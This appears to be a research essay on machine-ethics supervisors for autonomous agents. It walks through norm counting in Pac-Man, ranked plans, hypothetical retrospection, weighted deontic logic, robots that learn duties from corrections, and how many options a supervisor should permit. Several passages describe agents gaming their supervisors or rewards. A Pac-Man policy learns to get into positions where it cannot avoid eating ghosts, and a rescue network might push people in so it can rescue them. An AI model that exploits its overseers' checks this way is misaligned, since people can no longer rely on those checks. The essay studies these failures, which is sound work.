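In the hospital corridor, the lesser-evil algorithm would return two options, staying put and squeezing past the patient, because each breaks one norm. The robot would then squeeze past, because that has the higher task value. Most people would rather it reversed into the ward, but that breaks two norms, and each counts as much as the ban on knocking patients over. Priorities between norms don't fix this, because they determine which of two conflicting norms prevails, while the score still counts each norm once.

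The count also depends on how the designers divided the norms. If they had written the two ward norms as one, "don't disturb a ward at night", reversing would have tied with the other two actions.

The same effect occurs in Pac-Man's own norm base. Suppose he is in a straight corridor with a scared ghost on each side. If a single rule forbids eating ghosts of either colour, it counts against each of his three moves, so they all tie. Neufeld and colleagues tested a version with a separate rule for each ghost. In that version, two rules count against stopping and only one counts against moving in either direction, because either ghost could step onto Pac-Man if he stops. Stopping scores 4 − 2 = 2 and the other moves score 5 − 1 = 4, so the supervisor makes Pac-Man move towards a ghost.

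Splitting the rule is defensible here because Pac-Man might eat both ghosts if he stops. But the algorithm treats a split that reflects an extra victim the same way as one that somebody made to keep the norm base tidy.

### Duties that apply after a violation

Designers can also write norms about how to behave once another norm has been broken. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a robot must stay out of isolation rooms, but if it enters one, it must go for disinfection before it visits anyone else. The best-known puzzle about them is the gentle murderer, from a 1984 article by Forrester:

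1. Smith must not murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he must do it gently.
3. Smith murders Jones.

The sensible conclusion is that Smith ought to be gentle, although he ought not to murder Jones at all. Standard deontic logic wrongly yields a duty to murder Jones, because it extends an obligation to everything the obligatory act implies, and murdering gently implies murdering.

Neufeld and colleagues gave Pac-Man a norm of this kind: if he eats a ghost, he must be standing still. They also added rules that treat an obligation to make a risky move as an obligation to eat the ghost, and gave these rules priority over the ban on eating ghosts. The new norm therefore applies when the supervisor assumes a risky move. The researchers then returned to the trapped position from the log.

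| Move | Breaks the ban on eating | Breaks the duty to stand still | Returned before | Returned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | yes | yes | yes | no |
| East | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Stop | yes | no | yes | yes |

The supervisor now returns one move instead of three, leaving the policy no choice. It still records a violation, because stopping breaks the original ban. This demonstration covers only one position, but it suggests that designers who can foresee a dilemma can make up for the crude count by specifying the least harmful way through it.

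Neufeld and colleagues also tried relaxing a norm after a violation, which worked badly. In one variant, Pac-Man could eat any ghost for the rest of the game once he had eaten one. Over 1,000 games he broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain ban. They think the policy learned from the extra points to get into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost.

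### Ranking the plans

Designers can rank the wrongs instead of counting them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built such a ranking into ETHAN, the reasoner for unmanned aircraft described in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. ETHAN chooses between whole plans according to an ethical policy that its designers supply. The aircraft is also programmed with the Rules of the Air. According to Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions on a Road*, it selects the plan that best meets requirements designed to preserve human life, whatever those rules require.

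Dennis and colleagues proved that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs, so it chooses the least unethical plan only if it believes it has no ethical one. If the agent is flying an aircraft and wrongly believes a field is empty, it can land on someone without violating the proved property.

In the hospital corridor, the robot would reverse if people's safety ranked above quiet wards and the supervisor compared the most serious norm that each action breaks. Splitting the ward norms into ten rules would not change its choice.

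A ranking can still end in a tie. Alves and colleagues propose that a self-driving car should then hand control to the human driver. In their example, the car has a green light and a pedestrian is hurrying across. Keeping road users safe is worth 10 and obeying the traffic rules is worth 9, so the ethical module recommends braking. If another car is close behind, braking endangers the passengers, whose safety is also worth 10. The two plans then tie, so the driver has to take over.

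This follows a German ethics code under which nobody can program decisions in genuine life-and-death dilemmas in an ethically unquestionable way. The design had not been implemented. The example is a hard case for it because an inattentive driver would have perhaps a second to decide.

### Minimizing the objections to a choice

The corridor robot might squeeze past the patient without touching him, and neither a count nor a simple ranking reflects that chance. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure called hypothetical retrospection for such cases. The decision-maker imagines each way a choice could turn out and asks whether the choice would still be defensible, given what was known when it was made.

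Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program. It compares each possible outcome of one action with each possible outcome of another, and checks two questions for every moral principle:

1. Did this outcome violate the principle when the other outcome did not?
2. Was this action more likely to violate the principle than the other action was?

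If both answers are yes, there is an objection to the first outcome. The second question protects people who took a sensible risk and were unlucky. The program looks for an action with no objection to any of its outcomes. If there isn't one, it picks the action most likely to lead to an outcome that nobody can object to.

The test case was a university library system deciding whether to recommend a book to a student the night before an exam, based on the fact that all the other students had borrowed it. The recommendation would raise the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54% but misuse the other students' data. Kolker and colleagues applied two principles, one favouring a pass and one forbidding the misuse of data. Recommending the book breaks the data rule in every outcome, so its acceptability is 0. Saying nothing is open to objection only if the student fails, which has a probability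 of 0.7, so its acceptability is 0.3 and the system chooses it. Kolker and colleagues warn that combining incompatible theories can produce a "worst of both worlds" solution.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended the method to policies that cover many steps. They select the policy $\pi$ with the lowest non-acceptability,

$$N(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h)\,k(h),$$

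where $h$ runs over the ways the policy could turn out, $P(h)$ is the probability of each, and $k(h)$ is the number of moral theories that give rise to an objection.

The example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the short version, a delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his probability of surviving the wait is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die.

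Suppose one theory counts deaths, another forbids stealing, and they have equal rank. Waiting is open to objection whenever Hal dies, so its non-acceptability is 0.84. Stealing breaks the ban in every outcome, so its non-acceptability is 1.0, and Hal should wait. This result is odd because stealing would raise Hal's chance of survival from 16% to 75%.

The experiment used a longer version with 20 ten-minute steps. Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin and a 20% chance of being caught on the way to Carla's house. Carla has a 10% chance of dying at each step without hers. Hal can also leave money, and a large sum covers the cost of the insulin 70% of the time.

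| Theories considered | Policy selected | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Both equally, plus a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both, plus a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave a large sum | 0.147 |

With the ban on stealing, Hal now steals, whereas in the short version he waited. The ban adds 0.128 to the first row's figure. That amount is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, the chance that Hal survives two steps and nobody catches him. The ban therefore seems to have little effect on his choice mainly because he usually dies before he can steal anything.

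Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 in the first row comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. But by their own second question, it must come from the harm to Carla. No other policy gives Hal better prospects, so his welfare can't be a reason to object to this one.

Each run took less than 60 milliseconds, but the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computation to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny.

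### Weighing violations by severity

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, replaced the count of broken rules with a sum of weights. "Doxastic" means that the logic deals with beliefs. Each norm $n$ has a positive weight $v(n)$ for the severity of breaking it. The cost of a decision $d$ is the highest total that the agent can't rule out:

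$$\text{cost}(d)=\max_{w}\sum_{n\ \text{broken in}\ w}v(n),$$

where $w$ runs over the situations that fit both the decision and the agent's beliefs. The agent picks a decision with the lowest cost.

In the main example, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind. The car should move right to let it pass (weight 1), but it must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2), and it can't tell whether one is there.

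| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car stays in its lane, although moving right would have been better if the road was clear. Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case because an average would treat the possible situations as equally likely. If the car could estimate the probability $p$ that a cyclist was there, the average penalty for moving right would be $2p$, and the car should move right whenever $p$ was below one half. Under the worst-case rule, it blocks an ambulance even if the chance of a cyclist is one in a million.

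They also show that designers can remove this dilemma by writing the norms in terms of beliefs. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. Staying in the lane then breaks no norm. If every norm has this form and the car's beliefs are true, the best decision given its beliefs is also the best one in fact. The emergency vehicle still has to wait, though, and this no longer counts as a violation.

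Contrary-to-duty obligations need no special treatment here. Whatever the weights, breaking a duty and its follow-up duty gives a higher total penalty than breaking the first alone. In the trapped Pac-Man position, with weights of 5 for eating a ghost and 1 for not standing still, the penalty is 5 for stopping and 6 for moving.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that a MaxSAT solver, an existing type of optimization program, can find the best decision when the norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs. They have not yet tested how well this works on large problems.

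### What these methods assume about comparing wrongs

Counting violations treats them all as equally bad. Weights allow some to be worse than others, but they put all violations on a common scale, so enough small wrongs outweigh any large one. Suppose obstructing the emergency team has a weight of 10, endangering the patient 8, and breaking each ward norm 1. The robot reverses into the ward, which breaks two norms for a total weight of 2. If the norm base had a separate norm for each patient the robot might wake, and reversing broke nine norms in all, the total would be 9 and the robot would squeeze past the patient instead. Under a strict ranking, it would reverse even if that woke a hundred people.

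Hypothetical retrospection works without a common unit for comparing Hal's life with the wrong of stealing, but it counts objections from theories of equal rank equally, so the splitting problem returns. Replacing the ban on stealing with separate bans on stealing and trespassing would raise the non-acceptability of stealing in the short version from 1.0 to 2.0, although Hal would be doing the same thing.

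Any method that gives every option a single score also treats all options as comparable. If neither of two wrongs is worse and they aren't equally bad, their scores will still either tie or rank one above the other. A system that hands over to a human only when scores tie exactly, as in the car design, would miss most such cases.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that dilemmas with no agreed solution make it hard to define what a correct system would do, and they don't believe that collecting stakeholders' values is enough to guarantee correctness. The proof about the aircraft, for instance, shows that the aircraft follows its designers' ethical policy, but not that the policy is right.

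## Learning what is permitted from reasons and corrections

A supervisor with a fixed norm base needs all its norms before the agent starts work. Designers discovered a gap in the Pac-Man supervisor's norm base only after the agent had eaten a ghost, and they closed it by hand. Jahn and colleagues point out that rules written in advance must capture the full moral complexity of their setting but hardly ever do, especially for general-purpose systems.

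In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed a supervisor that starts with no norms and learns them from corrections. Dargasz (2025) built a version of it and tested it in simulation for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

### Reasons as defaults

Each correction contains a normative reason, which is a fact that counts for or against an action. For example, someone's drowning is a reason to rescue them. A reason still counts even when a stronger one outweighs it. Dargasz chose reasons because people often make competent moral decisions without knowing which ethical theory is correct. She argues that rewards commit a designer to judging actions by their consequences and fixed rules to a duty-based theory, whereas people who hold different theories can cite the same reasons.

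In the running example, a robot has to carry a package across a river by a narrow bridge. People walk around the area, and anyone who falls into the water drowns unless the robot pulls them out in time. If the robot walks into someone on the bridge, it may push them in.

Baum and colleagues represent the robot's reasons in a default logic by John Horty, the philosopher who also developed the logic of undominated actions. It has three parts: the facts of the situation, a set of defaults that each link a fact to a kind of action it favours, and a priority order among the defaults. The robot needs two defaults:

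$$\delta_1:\ \text{person on bridge}\rightarrow\text{avoid pushing}\qquad\qquad \delta_2:\ \text{person in water}\rightarrow\text{rescue}$$

To work out the robot's obligations, the program looks for a set of defaults that an ideal reasoner could accept together. Relative to such a set $S$, a default is binding if it passes three tests:

1. Its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the defaults in $S$.
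2. The facts and those conclusions do not imply the opposite of its own conclusion.
3. No default with higher priority, whose condition also holds, supports the opposite.

If $S$ contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it, Horty calls it a proper scenario.

| Facts | Priority | Proper scenarios | The robot must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on bridge | any | $\{\delta_1\}$ | avoid pushing |
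| Person in water | any | $\{\delta_2\}$ | rescue |
| Both, and it can do both | any | $\{\delta_1,\delta_2\}$ | do both |
| Both, but it can't do both | none | $\{\delta_1\}$ or $\{\delta_2\}$ | do one or the other |
| Both, but it can't do both | $\delta_2$ over $\delta_1$ | $\{\delta_2\}$ | rescue |

When the robot can't act on both defaults and neither has priority, accepting one rules out the other, so each is a proper scenario on its own. Once $\delta_2$ has priority, $\delta_1$ fails the third test, and the rescue is the only proper scenario left. If nobody is on the bridge or in the water, neither default applies and the robot can do whatever suits the delivery.

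When there are two proper scenarios, the robot has to satisfy one of them, but the logic doesn't determine which. The program picks one at random so that the robot doesn't get stuck between them. It picks before consulting the base agent, so task value doesn't affect the choice.

### From obligations to moves

An obligation such as "rescue" isn't one of the robot's moves, which are left, right, up, down, pull out and idle. For each obligation $\varphi$, the program therefore needs the set $T_\varphi(s)$ of moves that could begin a course of action fulfilling it. Two obligations conflict in a state if these sets have no move in common. Once the program has picked a proper scenario $S^*$, the filter keeps the moves that suit every obligation in it:

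$$F(s)=\bigcap_{\varphi\ \text{required by}\ S^*}T_\varphi(s).$$

Suppose the robot is directly above a person on the bridge, and someone else is in the water further down. To avoid pushing the person on the bridge, the robot can make any move except down, but it must move down to rescue the person in the water, so the two obligations conflict.

Baum and colleagues assume that the program already has these sets, but Dargasz used neural networks to learn them. Dargasz treated the duty not to push as a constraint and the duty to rescue as a goal. For the constraint, a "bridge-guarding" network estimates the risk of each move, and the filter removes any move that scores above 0.8. For the goal, a separate rescue network learns to get everyone out of the water as fast as possible. It returns a single move, which leaves the base agent no choice during a rescue.

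Dargasz argues that supervisors like Neufeld's only enforce constraints, and that some duties can't be expressed as constraints. Suppose someone can't climb out of the water but isn't going to drown. The robot ought to help eventually, but no particular delay violates this duty, because the robot could still help later. A filter that only removes violations would therefore never make the robot help.

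### One correction, step by step

The corrections come from a moral advisor, which both papers call a "moral judge". The advisor checks each move the robot makes and returns nothing if the move was acceptable. Otherwise, it states the kind of action it expected and the reason for it. Baum and colleagues expect people to find giving such corrections easy because they already criticize one another this way.

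Suppose the robot has no defaults yet and carries on with its delivery while someone is drowning. The advisor tells it that it should have rescued the person because they were in the water, and the program adds $\delta_2$. A similar correction after a collision adds $\delta_1$. The robot then reaches the position above the person on the bridge:

1. The program registers that one person is on the bridge and another is in the water, and that the two obligations conflict.
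2. It has no priority between them, so it finds two proper scenarios and happens to pick $\{\delta_1\}$.
3. The filter removes the move down. Of the other five moves, the base agent picks left because it is best for the delivery.
4. The advisor objects that the robot should have carried out a rescue because someone was in the water.
5. The program already has a default linking this fact to a rescue, so it doesn't add one.
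6. It ranks $\delta_2$ above every default in the scenario it acted on, which here means above $\delta_1$. It also adds any rankings that follow from combining this one with earlier ones.

The next time this happens, $\{\delta_2\}$ is the only proper scenario and the robot moves down.

If the program had picked $\{\delta_2\}$ by chance, the advisor would have had no reason to object, and the robot would still have had no priority between its defaults. The robot can also learn more from the last step than the advisor intended. If it had also been following a default against blocking ambulances, the correction would make it rank rescues above that default too, although the advisor never mentioned ambulances.

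### What the robot learned on the bridge

Dargasz's main test used a 7-by-7 grid with a single bridge. One person crossed the bridge. Another walked along the lower shore, always fell in at the same spot, and drowned 15 steps later unless the robot reached them first. A collision on the bridge always pushed the person in. The robot couldn't observe how long anyone had left before drowning.

The delivery and rescue networks each trained for 3,000 episodes, and the bridge-guarding network trained on 30,000 random starting positions. The robot then received feedback for 100 episodes from an advisor, a fixed-rule program that taught both duties and gave priority to rescue. Dargasz defends this priority on the assumption that the advisor doesn't know how long people can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push someone in. The robot learned both defaults and the priority between them.

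For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent on a combined reward for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. This required an ethical weight, which sets how much the moral part of the reward counts relative to the delivery. A method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculates the smallest weight at which the policy with the highest reward is certain to be the ethically best. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the agent always started from the same position, but covering every possible position required 3.56. The highest weight was needed when the agent was one step away from delivering the package and someone was in the water, because the reward for a rescue had to be large enough to make the agent turn back. The agent was trained with a weight of 3.45, slightly too low to guarantee the ethically best policy from every position.

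| 1,000 test episodes | Reason-based agent | Combined-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent made fewer rescues because fewer people fell in during its episodes, but it didn't leave anyone to drown during an episode. The combined-reward agent had learned where the person on the shore would fall, so it went to that spot and waited. The reason-based agent had no reason to go there until someone was in the water, and it often ended the episode by delivering the package before anyone fell in. Outside a simulation, the person would still have fallen in afterwards, and the robot might not have been near enough to help.

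The 44 pushes match the 44 episodes in which the robot detected a conflict between its duties. It followed its priority and took the fastest route to the person in the water, which meant pushing the person on the bridge. The combined-reward agent had learned that it had time to wait for the bridge to clear. Waiting one step reduced its rescue reward only slightly, while a push would have brought a penalty.

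The pushes may not even have saved much time. The rescue network sends the robot to the nearest person in the water, so the robot first pulled out the person it had just pushed in, then went on to the other. That took at least one extra move, and waiting for the person to step aside might have taken no longer.

### Random drownings and moved hazards

Dargasz regards the combined-reward agent's better results as a kind of overfitting, because the agent had learned the drowning time and the place of the accident on one particular map. A robot that relied on such details could fail elsewhere. To test her own agent under uncertainty, she made the outcomes random, so that a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person into the water, and started the agent in the conflict 1,000 times.

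| Chance of drowning per step | Drownings prevented | People pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The agent kept to its priority throughout. But the method for calculating the ethical weight works only when outcomes are certain, so there was no combined-reward agent to compare it with. The results therefore don't show whether rushing is better or worse than waiting. A designer could also train a combined-reward agent on many maps with varying drowning times, which would remove at least some of the overfitting.

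Both agents did badly when something in their surroundings moved. In one test, people fell into the water at a bridge instead of at the shore. The reason-based agent made only 99 rescues, although someone was in the water in 396 episodes, because its rescue network kept steering it to the old spot. The combined-reward agent made 61 rescues, and someone was in the water in 791 episodes. Dargasz could repair the reason-based agent by retraining only its rescue network, whereas the combined-reward agent needed a new ethical weight and a completely new policy.

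In another test, a person who had been on the left of two bridges was now on the right one. The combined-reward agent pushed people 195 times and completed only 477 deliveries. The reason-based agent made all its deliveries but pushed people 438 times and detected no conflicts, because its bridge-guarding network had only learned that the left bridge was dangerous. Its defaults still ruled out pushing anyone, so inspecting its reasons alone would not have revealed the problem.

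Retraining the bridge-guarding network stopped the pushes, but the robot then completed only 586 deliveries because its delivery network still steered it toward the right bridge. The delivery network needed retraining too, with the filter on. Dargasz had seen the same problem in an earlier test with a blocked bridge, where an agent trained without the filter made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes, while one trained with it made all 1,000.

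The reason-based design also worked on a larger map of 9 by 9 squares, with three bridges and four people. Someone was in the water in 577 episodes, and the agent made 568 rescues. It pushed 40 people, again one for each conflict it detected. The calculation of the combined-reward agent's ethical weight did not finish within the two-hour limit.

### Do the right reasons matter if the outcome is worse?

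Dargasz argues that an action is morally justifiable if normative reasons sufficiently support it, even if another action would have turned out better. People can also read the robot's defaults and priorities, so they know what to expect and can correct particular mistakes. She also values what she calls moral robustness, meaning that an agent's behaviour changes only as much as the moral circumstances do. Unlike the reason-based agent, an agent that maximizes a reward might suddenly switch from waiting to pushing when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, at a threshold nobody chose.

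But the agent didn't change its behaviour at 30% either, when most of its rescues failed and it was still pushing people in nearly half the episodes. Robustness in Dargasz's sense should also require an agent to respond when circumstances change significantly. She acknowledges this limitation and compares it to the charge that duty-based ethics is fanatical, because people who never break a rule may allow a catastrophe.

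If the robot has time to wait, that is a reason against pushing someone, so the robot's set of reasons in the main test was incomplete. The advisor didn't know the drowning time because the experiment was set up that way, so it is hard to call the robot's choice justified on that basis alone. A robot that could estimate the time left would have a reason to use the estimate.

Dargasz suggests two ways to include such facts, neither of which she has implemented. One is to reword the rescue duty as "rescue people before they drown", which conflicts with "avoid pushing" only when time is short. But this duty alone would give the robot no reason to help someone who is stuck in the water but safe. She therefore proposes three ranked duties: rescue people before they drown, then avoid pushing anyone, then rescue people as soon as possible.

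The other way uses a version of Horty's logic in which defaults can rank other defaults. For instance, avoiding a push takes priority if a safe move still leaves a good enough chance of a rescue; otherwise, the rescue takes priority. Someone has to decide what counts as good enough, but the threshold would be part of a default that people can read and dispute, rather than hidden in a reward.

A duty to act as fast as possible can also set the base agent back more than necessary. In another test, someone was stuck in the water but in no danger, and a slightly longer route to them passed the delivery point. Both agents took the direct route. Dargasz thinks the detour would probably have been permissible, and a supervisor that tolerated some delay could have allowed it. The combined-reward agent even walked around the delivery point when right next to it, probably because delivering would have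 ended the episode before the rescue.

### When the advisor is wrong or inconsistent

The robot can't distinguish good advice from bad, and it has no way to reject a correction. If the advisor teaches it to let people drown to avoid inconveniencing anyone on the bridge, it will learn that priority as readily as any other, though people who read its defaults could notice the mistake.

Dargasz discusses who should have this authority and suggests involving ethicists. Public opinion might reflect vague intuitions or passing moods, and relying on it could make right and wrong depend on popularity. She adds that the robot could perhaps start with some reasons that a wide range of ethical theories support. That seems sensible for safety too, since the advisor can only correct a mistake after the robot has made it, and in a hospital that mistake could be knocking a patient over.

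A correct objection can also have no effect. Dargasz's simulated advisor expected the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, and to rescue people in the order they had fallen in. The robot's networks had learned only to avoid collisions and to start with the nearest person. The advisor kept objecting, but the program ignored the objections because the robot was already following the reasons the advisor cited. Corrections of this kind can change which duties the robot recognizes, but not how it carries them out.

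How it carries them out depends on rewards that Dargasz wrote by hand, and these are easy to get wrong. She rewarded the rescue network only when the last person was out of the water. If she had rewarded each rescue, the network would probably have learned to push people in in order to rescue them. She proposes learning these rewards from human feedback as well.

Advisors may also contradict each other or themselves. Baum and colleagues leave this problem to future work, and it did not arise in the simulation because the advisor always applied the same rules. Suppose one nurse teaches the robot that rescuing someone takes priority over not pushing someone, and another later teaches it the reverse. If the program follows the published procedure literally, it adds the second ranking without removing the first. Each default then defeats the other whenever the two duties conflict, so the robot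 has no duty either to rescue the person in the water or to avoid pushing the one on the bridge. A real system would at least have to detect the contradiction and ask someone to resolve it. Jahn and colleagues, whose GRACE architecture extends this design, still plan to test how well it can take advice from human overseers.

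## Returning several equally good options instead of one

When a supervisor finds several equally good actions, its designer has to decide whether it returns all of them or only one. If two duties conflict and neither has priority, Dargasz's program picks one at random, before the base agent's preferences can affect the choice. The Pac-Man supervisor passes on every compliant move, or every move tied for least bad if none comply. The policy then selects among them.

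### What a single answer costs

In the night-route example, returning only one action can lower the robot's task performance without helping the patients. Routes A, B and C wake nobody and have task values of 3, 7 and 5. If the supervisor returns all three, the robot takes B and gets 7. If the supervisor picks one at random, the robot gets (3 + 7 + 5)/3 = 5 on average. The loss depends on how much the task values of the tied actions vary. A supervisor with access to the task values could avoid the loss by returning B, but a separate ethics module usually doesn't have that access.

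A single answer can also misrepresent what ethics requires. In Horty's logic the robot has no obligation to take B, because A and C are undominated too. If the supervisor returns only B, readers of its output may conclude that A and C were wrong, and an agent that learns from its verdicts will learn to avoid them. Liao and colleagues' formal model of the value-driven agent keeps required and optional actions distinct. When the principle ranks two actions equally, they see no ethical justification for choosing one over the other. The arguments for the two actions then attack each other, and there can be two acceptable sets of arguments, one supporting each action. Every acceptable set would support a required action, but only some would support an optional one. Someone who asked why the robot had warned a patient could therefore find out whether it had any alternative.

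However, accuracy only requires the supervisor to report ties, not to let the base agent choose between the tied options. The supervisor could return only B, with a note that A and C were equally good.

A longer list also gives the agent a fallback. If a locked door blocks B, the robot can switch to C without consulting the supervisor again. This saves little time in Pac-Man, where the supervisor runs before every move and usually takes about a millisecond. The fallback may also be out of date, since the reason the staff locked the door could also have changed which routes are harmless. Spare options are more useful when each check is slow or expensive. If a language-model agent is equally likely to propose any of three safe actions and the supervisor accepts only one of them, the agent needs three proposals on average, compared with one if the supervisor accepts all three.

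Fairness is another reason to keep ties. If two patients often press their call buttons at the same moment and the robot always goes to the lower bed number, the same patient always waits. Returning both options makes a fair choice possible, but something must still choose between them fairly. In the grid simulation, the filter returned every tied move, and the base agent's fixed preference among them still left one human in far more danger than the other.

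The strongest reason to return fewer options is that the supervisor may be wrong. Suppose that on one night in ten it fails to notice the two patients beside route D and treats D as harmless. Because D is worth 9, the robot takes it on all of those nights and wakes an average of 0.2 patients per night. If the supervisor picked at random from the same four routes, the robot would take D on a quarter of those nights and wake an average of 0.05. When harmful actions tend to have higher task values, an agent that optimizes its task will keep choosing the ones the supervisor wrongly permits. The same can happen when the supervisor's assessment is merely crude, as in the trapped Pac-Man position, where the tied moves were not equally risky.

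### Forbidding only what has to be forbidden

In supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, a supervisor keeps a machine within a specification by disabling some of its possible actions. A maximally permissive supervisor allows every action that it safely can, so any other correct supervisor permits the same actions or fewer.

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, combine this idea with reinforcement learning. They model the robot and its surroundings as players in a game, and first compute a strategy that may allow several actions in each state. The robot then learns which of the allowed actions earn the most reward. A maximally permissive strategy includes every strategy that is certain to meet the specification, so the best one the robot can learn within it is also the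 best acceptable one overall. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) sets up the same problem for social and ethical norms, and its method searches for the policy with the highest utility among those that satisfy the norms.

This guarantee doesn't cover every kind of specification. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, an agent earns 10 points for each step it stays in one state, but it must eventually leave. Staying one step longer always earns more points, but staying forever breaks the rule, so no strategy with a finite memory is optimal. The duty to help someone eventually, which Dargasz discusses, has the same structure. The designer would have to add a deadline or rank helping sooner above helping later.

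Often no strategy is certain to succeed. For such cases, Oura, Ushio and Sakakibara (2021), in *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems*, construct a supervisor that maximizes the probability of meeting the specification. It also lets the system reach as many as possible of the states from which success can still be secured. They warn that a designer can't generally build such a supervisor by combining the best individual controllers, because the combined system behaves differently. For example, passing a patient on the left and passing on the right might both be safe, while starting on the left and then changing sides is not.

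### A proof that ties do no harm to the optimum

In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (October 2026), Gu and Zhu proved a result about ties for language-model agents that use software tools. When their supervisor refuses a tool call, the agent may propose another, and each proposal requires a call to the language model. They measure how much a supervisor hinders the agent partly by the expected number of language-model calls until the task ends.

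They first show that permitting everything safe can hinder the agent more. In their example, the agent can go straight to its goal or enter a "room" on the way. The room is safe, but an agent inside it may keep proposing an unsafe action that the supervisor has to refuse. Let $a$ be the probability that the agent proposes entering the room and $b$ the probability that, once inside, it proposes the unsafe action. The expected numbers of calls are

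$$\text{room allowed: }1+\frac{a}{1-b},\qquad\qquad \text{room refused: }\frac{1}{1-a}.$$

With $a=0.5$ and $b=0.9$, the agent needs 6 calls if the supervisor allows the room and 2 if it doesn't. But the stricter supervisor depends on good estimates. If the true values are $a=0.99$ and $b=0.01$, refusing the room raises the expected number of calls from 2 to 100.

Several supervisors may tie for hindering the agent least. Gu and Zhu prove that one of them permits every action that any of the others permits in the states they reach. It accepts a safe action whenever accepting leads to no more hindrance than refusing.

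The proof relies on a property of averages. Let $J$ be the expected number of calls from the current state under some set of permitted actions, and let $J_t$ be the expected number still needed after another action $t$. Adding $t$ to the set changes the cost to

$$J_{\text{new}}=\theta J+(1-\theta)J_t,\qquad 0<\theta<1.$$

The new cost lies between $J$ and $J_t$, so it falls if $J_t$ is smaller than $J$, rises if $J_t$ is larger, and stays the same if they are equal. The supervisor can therefore add all the tied actions one after another and still be optimal.

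For instance, suppose the agent goes straight to the goal in 60% of its proposals, asks for the room in 20%, and reads a file or lists a directory in the other 20%, which doesn't advance the task. If the supervisor refuses the room, the agent needs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, calls on average. Permitting the two file operations, as the supervisor in the theorem does, gives the same average as refusing them, because either way the agent has used one call and is still at the start.

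The costs in this theorem are model calls or refusals, not harm to people. The averaging argument would also work for harm if $J$ were the expected total future harm. It wouldn't justify treating actions as tied just because they cause the same immediate harm, which was the mistake in the grid simulation. Gu and Zhu also assume that the agent proposes each safe action with some positive probability. A base agent that always takes the action it ranks highest on the list could read the same file forever, so its designer needs a separate guarantee that it will finish.

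### Near-ties and slack

Exact ties are common when a supervisor counts broken rules but rare when it estimates risks. Suppose its simulator predicts that quiet routes A, B and C will wake an average of 0.00, 0.02 and 0.01 patients. A supervisor that returns only the route with the lowest estimate leaves the robot with A, which has a task value of 3. The robot then gives up 4 points of task value on every delivery to avoid waking one patient in 50 nights, a difference that may be smaller than the simulator's error.

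Slack restores the other routes by keeping every action whose harm is within a fixed margin of the lowest.

| Slack | Routes kept | Robot takes | Task value | Patients woken on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 3 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | A, C | C | 5 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | B | 7 | 0.02 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | D | 9 | 2 |

With a slack of 2, the set includes D, and the robot wakes two people to gain 2 extra points. Like a good-enough threshold, slack lets the agent cause extra harm up to the margin. But the margin is measured from the best available action, so the set is never empty, even when every route is bad.

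Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, worked out how to use slack when an agent acts over many steps. They rank several objectives in strict order and calculate a long-run value $Q_i(s,a)$ for each objective $i$. Starting with all the actions, the agent filters them by one objective after another:

$$A_{i+1}(s)=\Bigl\{a\in A_i(s):\ \max_{a'\in A_i(s)}Q_i(s,a')-Q_i(s,a)\le\eta_i\Bigr\}.$$

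Here $\eta_i$ is the slack for a single decision. A small loss at every step could add up to a large one, so Wray and colleagues derive it from the total loss $\delta_i$ that the designer will accept on that objective:

$$\eta_i=(1-\gamma)\,\delta_i.$$

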